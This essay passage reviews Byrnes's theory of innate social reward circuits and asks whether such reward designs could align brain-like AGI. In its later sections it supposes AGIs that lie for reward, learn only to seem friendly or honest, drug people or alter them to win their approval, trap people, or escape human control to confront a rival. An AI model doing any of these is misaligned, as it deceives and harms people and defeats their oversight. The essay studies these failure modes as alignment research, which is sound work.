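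Attention may also matter. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders videos of hands that caressed, hurt or rejected another hand. Brain areas that respond to one's own actions and feelings were less active in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, the difference became much smaller. The offenders may be able to read another person's feelings but seldom do so without trying. In Byrnes's circuit, that would be a weakness in the social attention reflex or whatever triggers it, and not necessarily in arousal.

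Byrnes's conjecture also conflicts with his suggestion in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that it would be more elegant if arousal made all good things seem better and all bad things seem worse. People with low arousal would then care less about food, money and pain, as well as about other people. But sociopaths can pursue their own interests eagerly, and to explain this he needs arousal to affect social rewards more than most other rewards. Researchers could test whether it does by measuring a person's arousal and effort while they work for money, for praise and for a friend's relief.

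### Autism and reputation

Byrnes thinks many autistic people have the opposite problem, an arousal system that reacts too easily. He adds that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, so eye contact feels bad even when the other person is pleased. People who avoid eye contact for this reason should have ordinary compassion but less concern for reputation, the reverse of Phoebe.

Keise Izuma and colleagues (2011) tested concern for reputation in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*. Autistic and non-autistic adults decided whether to give their own money to charity, both alone and in front of an observer. The non-autistic adults gave more when watched, while the autistic adults gave about the same either way. Both groups did better on a test of attention when watched, so the autistic adults had not simply ignored the observer.

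The experiment doesn't show why they gave the same amount. They might not have wanted the observer's approval, or they might not have thought about what the observer would infer from a donation. Eilidh Cage and colleagues (2013) found the same result for charity in *Reputation management: evidence for ability but reduced propensity in autism*. But when the observer could later give them money, autistic adults gave the observer more while being watched, so they could evidently manage their reputation when it was useful. The effect was smaller than in other adults.

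In *"Putting on my best normal"* (2017), Laura Hull and colleagues asked 92 autistic adults about hiding their autistic traits in company. Many described exhausting efforts to fit in, often to make friends or avoid being bullied. These people cared a great deal about how others saw them, at least as a means to those ends. "Insensitive to reputation" is therefore too broad a description of autistic people, and Byrnes's explanation could apply to at most some of them.

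### Children with almost no cortex

If people learned all their social rewards through a rich world model, children without a cortex should show little interest in others. A few children are born with almost no cortex, usually because damage before birth destroyed most of the upper brain and left fluid in its place. The brainstem and hypothalamus often survive.

*Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children*, by Alan Shewmon, Gregory Holmes and Paul Byrne (1999), describes four such children, aged 5 to 17, who could tell familiar people from strangers, responded socially and had favourite pieces of music. Björn Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) describes smiles, laughter and evident pleasure in company among children with this condition, after he spent a week with five of their families.

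The evidence from these children supports the idea that deeper parts of the brain contribute social responses of their own, but it doesn't rule out learning. The children had to learn who was familiar, perhaps with surviving pieces of cortex or other learning areas, and their parents had rewarded their smiles for years. The most devoted observers may also have read too much into some expressions.

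Neither account describes pride, guilt or objections to an unfair share. All three would presumably require concepts that such a child can't form, even if the inborn rewards behind them were intact.

The responses they do show are not specifically human either. Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sue Hamilton (1981) destroyed the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, in newborn hamsters. The hamsters still grew up to play and to care for their young. Hamsters lost play and some maternal care only when the damage extended to evolutionarily older tissue along the midline of the brain.

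## Whether a reward design taken from animals could be enough for brain-like AGI

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that a laboratory works out how the cortex learns and builds an AGI on the same principles. The AGI is very capable, but it is indifferent to people and lies whenever a lie brings more reward. Its programmers can write any reward function they like, and they ask Byrnes what to write. He starts from the inborn social rewards of humans, but researchers can study the hypothalamus much more closely in mice than in people. If the programmers had a complete account of a mouse's reward circuits, how much of the reward function could they write?

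The question matters only if somebody builds AGI this way. Marblestone points out in Asterisk that large language models work differently, and that Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety if such models are enough for AGI.

### The parts of a reward design

The code would need triggers, which are crude events that switch on a social reward. Soft touch is one for a lonely mouse. For an AGI meant to care about people, the triggers might be faces and voices.

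A brain-like AGI would also need internal signals that represent what a person seems to feel. Byrnes thinks that in humans a predictor learns these signals from the observer's own pain and pleasure, but an AGI may have neither. Programmers could give it feelings like ours and let it learn in the same way. They could also write its concepts of feelings by hand, but he doubts this makes sense, because the hard part is how a feeling relates to everything else in the world. Or they could train it on a lot of video, then search its learned world model for the concept of human distress and connect the reward to that. He leans towards this last approach. Evolution could not use it because genes have to specify a circuit before any learning happens, whereas programmers can inspect the system afterwards. The symbol grounding problem may therefore be easier for engineers than it was for evolution.

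Signs determine whether another person's pleasure feels good or bad, and strengths determine how much it counts relative to other rewards. Learning-rate control determines when the predictors update. For example, when a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons signal how far each note is from the song it is copying. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the performance doesn't change what the bird has learned. Byrnes's circuit needs a similar switch for its predictor of feelings.

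Finally, the design needs a developmental schedule, which sets when each drive switches on and what the system experiences then. A gosling with a working mother detector could still attach to the wrong animal if its learning window opened a month late.

| Part | What mice can supply | What needs monkeys or apes | What needs humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | How a detector connects to the hypothalamus | Detectors of faces and gaze | How people react to speech and friendly eye contact |
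| Internal signals | Circuits for pain, arousal and loneliness | How facial expressions convey feelings | Which signals go with which reported feelings |
| Signs and strengths | How one group of cells inhibits another | Why bonobos tolerate strangers and chimpanzees often don't | The actual values, and how they vary |
| Learning-rate control | When predictors learn and when they stop | Whether the same switch works for faces | Whether it works for language and imagined people |
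| Schedule | The order in which drives mature | The effects of a long childhood | The effects of teaching, praise and culture |

Studies of mice can reveal much of the general plan, because researchers can switch the animals' cells on and off and see what changes, as they did in the loneliness experiments. Such experiments are possible less often for the columns further to the right in the table, so the parts most specific to humans are also the hardest to study.

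Byrnes wants to get some of the human data from research on personality. He thinks people differ partly because the same inborn drives vary in strength from person to person. If so, programmers could use a theory that traced an adult's honesty or cruelty back to those strengths to decide which ones to copy. But comparing people with one another can only reveal what varies among them, so it won't reveal any component that every human has and chimpanzees lack.

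### Replacing a mouse's nose

Suppose programmers copy a mouse's circuits for company and comfort exactly, but replace the smell-based detector of other mice with software that recognises human faces and voices. Byrnes expects ordinary machine learning to be good enough for that recognition. What would the AGI come to want?

If a broad version of the learning view is right, this one replacement could be nearly enough. The AGI would find people rewarding to be with and would use its rich world model to learn what they praise and resent. It would come to care about its reputation and about strangers much as a child does, provided people treated it much as they treat children. A stricter version would leave out the social circuits and rely on needs such as food. But a child learns to value its parents partly because it can't survive without them, and a capable AGI might soon not need anyone.

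If the adjusted-circuit view is right, the AGI would have the right parts but some wrong numbers. Suppose the copied circuit treats a stare as a threat, so being stared at lowers the friend-or-enemy setting by 1. A user whose setting is normally +0.6 looks straight at the AGI and smiles at its work. With her pleasure at +1 and arousal at 1, the reward is 1 × (0.6 − 1) × 1 = −0.4, so the AGI learns not to please people who are looking at it. If the stare had no effect on the setting, the reward would be +0.6. The programmers could fix this by changing one number, but they would need human data or a lot of trial and error to find out which one.

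If the new-circuit view is right, changing the numbers in a reward design taken from animals won't help. Perhaps mice respond to a companion's touch and squeaks, and only humans have a circuit that responds to what a companion feels. An AGI with the mouse design would then want people around without caring whether they enjoyed it, and could satisfy that drive by preventing them from leaving.

The programmers might try to find missing parts of the reward design by training many versions and comparing them. Byrnes assumes such systems will need far less computing power than most people expect, so this may be practical. However, a version that only learned to seem friendly would look like a success, and a powerful one could do serious harm before anybody noticed the mistake.

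### Maps of the steering areas

Byrnes and Marblestone both want researchers to find the parts by mapping brains. A connectome is a diagram of every neuron in a brain and the connections between them. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that connectomes would help most with the hypothalamus and brainstem. A diagram of the cortex mainly shows what one animal has learned, and only indirectly how it learned it. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of separate circuits with specific functions, and researchers have traced few of them thoroughly, except those relevant to a disease such as obesity.

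Byrnes also cares about which parts of the brain researchers understand first. Most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and ask how reward signals change what a brain has learned. Byrnes wants to know how the brain calculates those signals. If researchers understand the cortex first, people could build AGI before anyone knows how to make it compassionate.

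Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, propose that the US government spend $150 million over five years on the connectomes of five small mammals. They chose a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat because the social lives of these animals differ widely. Tree shrews defend territories, for example, while naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. A circuit found in all five would probably be evolutionarily old, while one found only in the vole might be involved in pair bonding. Marblestone and Payne think new microscopes and software could soon reduce the cost of a mouse connectome from a projected billion dollars to about $30 million. One of them heads a non-profit developing the cheaper method, so this estimate may be optimistic.

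So far, researchers have completed such maps only for much smaller brains. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. We can learn about rewards even from a fly's wiring. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the brain area where flies learn associations, so a fly seems to have many specialised teaching signals instead of one.

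In mice, the best-known map covers a cubic millimetre that includes part of the visual cortex. It contains more than half a billion connections, according to Princeton University (2025). The whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger. The follow-up programme is expected to take many years, according to BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*. One of its projects, led from Harvard, aims to map 10 cubic millimetres, or about 2% of a mouse brain. Its target is the hippocampal formation, according to the grant summary, NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*. This area is important for memory and belongs to the Learning Subsystem, so even if the project fully succeeds, the hypothalamus will remain unmapped.

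Some connectome teams have also lost federal funding. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that Harvard offered to help cover up to 80% of lost grants, but only until June 2026. The wider programme continues, and NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* invites applications for new mapping technologies until February 2027.

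Primate maps are much coarser. Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes a plan to trace the long-range connections of hundreds of thousands of macaque neurons, which would show where the neurons send their signals but not every connection they make. In 2023 Byrnes hoped for a complete primate connectome in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. But Forrest Collman, who works on the mouse maps, told the New York Times "We are not going there anytime soon" when discussing the human brain, which is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's (Zimmer, 2025).

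If the learning view is right, the five small mammals could supply most of what is needed. But they can't reveal a circuit that only humans have, and Byrnes has "serious concerns" that human social drives differ importantly even from those of chimpanzees. If the adjusted-circuit view is right, even a wiring diagram of a human brain could miss the important difference. Giving meadow voles extra vasopressin receptors changed their attachments without adding a type of neuron, and a diagram that recorded only connections might look the same before and after. Byrnes therefore wants maps that also show which cells make and receive chemicals like vasopressin. He adds that people would still have to interpret the maps and test their ideas with experiments.

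### A human-like system and a safe one

A reward design could reproduce human motives perfectly and still be dangerous. People with normal social instincts have run slave plantations and started wars. If programmers copied a typical person's instincts into an AI, it would have compassion, but also spite, status-seeking and what Byrnes calls "teenage angst".

Byrnes doesn't want to copy human drives exactly. He would keep the friend-or-enemy setting above zero for everyone, which would remove Schadenfreude Reward and a related wish to provoke enemies. An AGI without spite could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But in his circuit, the observer uses its own feelings to read other people's, so an AGI that had never felt anger might misread an angry person. Byrnes thinks it may need a little spite after all, perhaps only during training. A change that makes the system less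 human could therefore make it safer in one way but worse at understanding people.

A system might also be safe without being much like a human. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need only lead to safe behaviour whenever it actually has an opportunity to do something dangerous. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested an AGI that, unlike most people, would be so averse to risk that it would always prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that if this AGI feared a dangerous rival, it might decide that escaping to deal with the rival was safer than advising humans who could ignore it.

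His more modest reason to start with humans is that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently similar AGI should be able to as well, and if they can't, we are in trouble anyway. This is a reasonable argument for studying human drives, but it leaves open which humans to copy and how they would behave with far more power than anyone has ever had.

### Pleasure without consent

An AGI whose only social motive is Sympathy Reward would want people to feel good but have no reason to care how they come to feel that way. Byrnes expects a very powerful system like this to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Adding Approval Reward should make the system averse to this plan, because people who learned of it would be horrified. In humans, Approval Reward also leads to pride, and to respect for norms and other people's wishes.

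A simple formula shows how the two rewards might compete:

reward = s × pleasure + a × approval

Here s and a are the strengths of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Plan | Pleasure | Approval | Reward if s = 1, a = 0 | Reward if s = 1, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with what they ask for | 2 | +1 | 2 | 12 |
| Drug everyone | 10 | −1 | 10 | 0 |
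| Drug everyone and make them adore the AGI | 10 | +1 | 10 | 20 |

An AGI with sympathy alone would prefer drugging people to helping them. Adding a strong wish for approval reverses this preference, but only until the AGI is powerful enough to carry out the third plan. The wish for approval then makes matters worse, because the AGI can get approval by altering the people who give it.

Byrnes presents this dispute as a conversation between a pessimist and an optimist, both of whom represent his own views. The optimist argues that Sympathy Reward must have a suitable strength. If it is extremely strong, the AGI cares only about pleasure, and if it is extremely weak, it has no effect, so some strength in between should influence the AGI without overwhelming everything else. In the table, helping beats drugging everyone as long as a is more than four times s. But if a more capable AGI could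 produce 1,000 units of pleasure instead of 10, a would have to be more than 499 times s. A suitable setting may exist at every level of ability but differ between levels, so programmers would need to limit how much extra pleasure can count.

### Good conduct without equals

The third plan is an extreme case of a more general worry. Perhaps people behave well because there is always some chance of getting caught if they don't. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superhuman AGI could make plans in which getting caught was practically impossible, and the pessimist thinks nothing would then restrain it.

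The optimist replies that Byrnes has misdescribed his own motive. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind it, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing in public if he is sure he is right. So he isn't mainly afraid of disapproval. He takes pride in being honest, and he can fail at that in private. People also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. (The pessimist points out that some people write stories in which the character compliments them.)

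If the optimist is right, the AGI judges the third plan by how the people it admires would see it now, before the drugs. The approval in that row becomes −1, the total falls to 0, and helping again has the highest total.

The pessimist answers that pride needs real encounters to sustain it, and that people with unchecked power often become corrupt. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and even he depended on millions of other people. Marblestone discusses a better comparison, suggested by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A baby can strongly influence its much more powerful mother because of her maternal instinct. Inborn care can therefore survive a large difference in power, at least when it evolved specifically for that relationship.

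The optimist also suggests that programmers could adjust whatever makes human goodness depend on real encounters. But this raises the problem of learning-rate control. Suppose the AGI's sense of what is good comes from detectors of smiles and kind voices. If it keeps learning from them, some new technology will eventually produce smiles without happy people, and the AGI will come to value those smiles. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until its old values no longer refer to what they once did. A gosling can stop learning after a few hours because it will never need to revise what counts as its mother. Byrnes would mostly let the learning continue, as it does in people, and rely on the AGI's own foresight to protect the values it cares about.

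Byrnes expects foresight to also help with gradual change. The pessimist fears that an AGI could respect every norm while slowly shifting the norms towards maximum pleasure. The optimist thinks an AGI that took pride in respecting people would notice the pattern and object, whereas human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it. Byrnes concludes that motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with the right design, which he doesn't yet have.

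The case for optimism depends on a kind of pride that no experiment has found in mice. Even in people, this pride may not be strong enough to keep them honest when no one is watching.

### Who would count as a person

The detectors of faces and voices also determine whom the AGI cares about. It may be as indifferent to people they miss as most of us are to bacteria, and it may spend resources on the happiness of teddy bears if they respond too readily. Software that recognises speech would also respond to another machine with a pleasant voice, but not to someone who can only type.

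Learned predictors should correct some of these mistakes, but motivation could introduce others, as it does in people. If a group's suffering got in the way of the AGI's plans, the AGI would have a motive to think of that group as less than people.

Byrnes would tune the detectors to people rather than animals. He expects that an AGI that respects human wishes would also treat animals well, because people mostly want that when it requires no sacrifice. That condition is a serious limitation, since people now accept a great deal of animal suffering in exchange for cheap food.

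### No body, childhood or village

Human social drives have always developed in a human body, among other humans, at human speed. An AGI that thinks 100 times faster than a person would experience a one-minute wait for a reply as 100 minutes. It might get most of its experience from its own thoughts and other machines, and very little from people.

This is the biggest problem for the learning view, which depends on years of other people's reactions. An AGI could read every book about how parents raise children without ever being scolded itself. The books would improve its world model, but its learned values would change only if something produced a reward. *Endogenous alignment* (2026) adds that praise and punishment work on children because they already have instincts that make them responsive. Even a perfect upbringing might therefore have little effect on an AGI without those instincts,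 and an AGI's instincts might develop badly if it had the right ones but not the upbringing.

As a partial substitute, Byrnes suggests having the AGI watch large amounts of video, which would help train Sympathy Reward. Video can't train Approval Reward in the same way, because the people on the screen aren't reacting to the AGI. It would also need live conversations in which it solves a problem and someone responds with pleasure or annoyance. Unlike parents, programmers could use face recognition to choose whose approval counts most.

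However, the AGI might learn the wrong lesson from these conversations. If it admires Hugh, a man who values honesty, it might learn only to seem honest, since that is enough to please Hugh and is probably easier to learn. Byrnes therefore puts more hope in a second route to pride. People who love wine tend to admire others who love it, and then take pride in loving it themselves. Similarly, an AGI that hated being confused might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing so itself.

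The second route shows how an old drive could support a new motive. Many animals explore and investigate, so a dislike of confusion may well be ancient. The pride in honesty would come from combining that dislike with Approval Reward and a rich world model. Byrnes is still unsure how the combination works. He also finds it odd that the best plan for an AGI would be so roundabout, and hopes someone will find a more general principle behind it.

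### Millidge's more hopeful view

Millidge thinks copying the right circuit matters much less. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that care for others arises when the values an agent learns for itself generalize to them. If so, an AGI could acquire some of that care without any social reward. Millidge is hopeful because such a system will probably learn from human writing, in human-made environments, with goals that matter to people. Its concepts of human experience could then be close to its concepts of its own experience.

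He also sees ways to strengthen the effect. Programmers could choose training data that brings those concepts closer together, or edit the concepts directly. During training, they could show the system people in various situations and measure how much value it assigns to their pleasure and pain. Nobody can do this with a child, and it would let programmers notice early if the system began to care less.

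Byrnes objects that learning removes the spillover. This objection is weaker for brain-like AGI than for humans, because programmers can switch off learning while the system watches people, even if evolution never did the same in humans.

Millidge describes this as a natural "hook" on which programmers could build, not a complete solution, and he expects almost any such mechanism to break down under strong enough optimisation. He also worries that an AGI spread across a data centre may have little in common with humans, who have two legs and brains that nobody can copy. One reader made the same point about drives, arguing that people can feel for someone in pain because they have been in pain themselves, but an AGI may have no comparable experience.

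That difference limits what the spillover could achieve. An AGI rewarded only for proving theorems might be glad whenever a person proved one, but it would have no reason to mind that the person was hungry.
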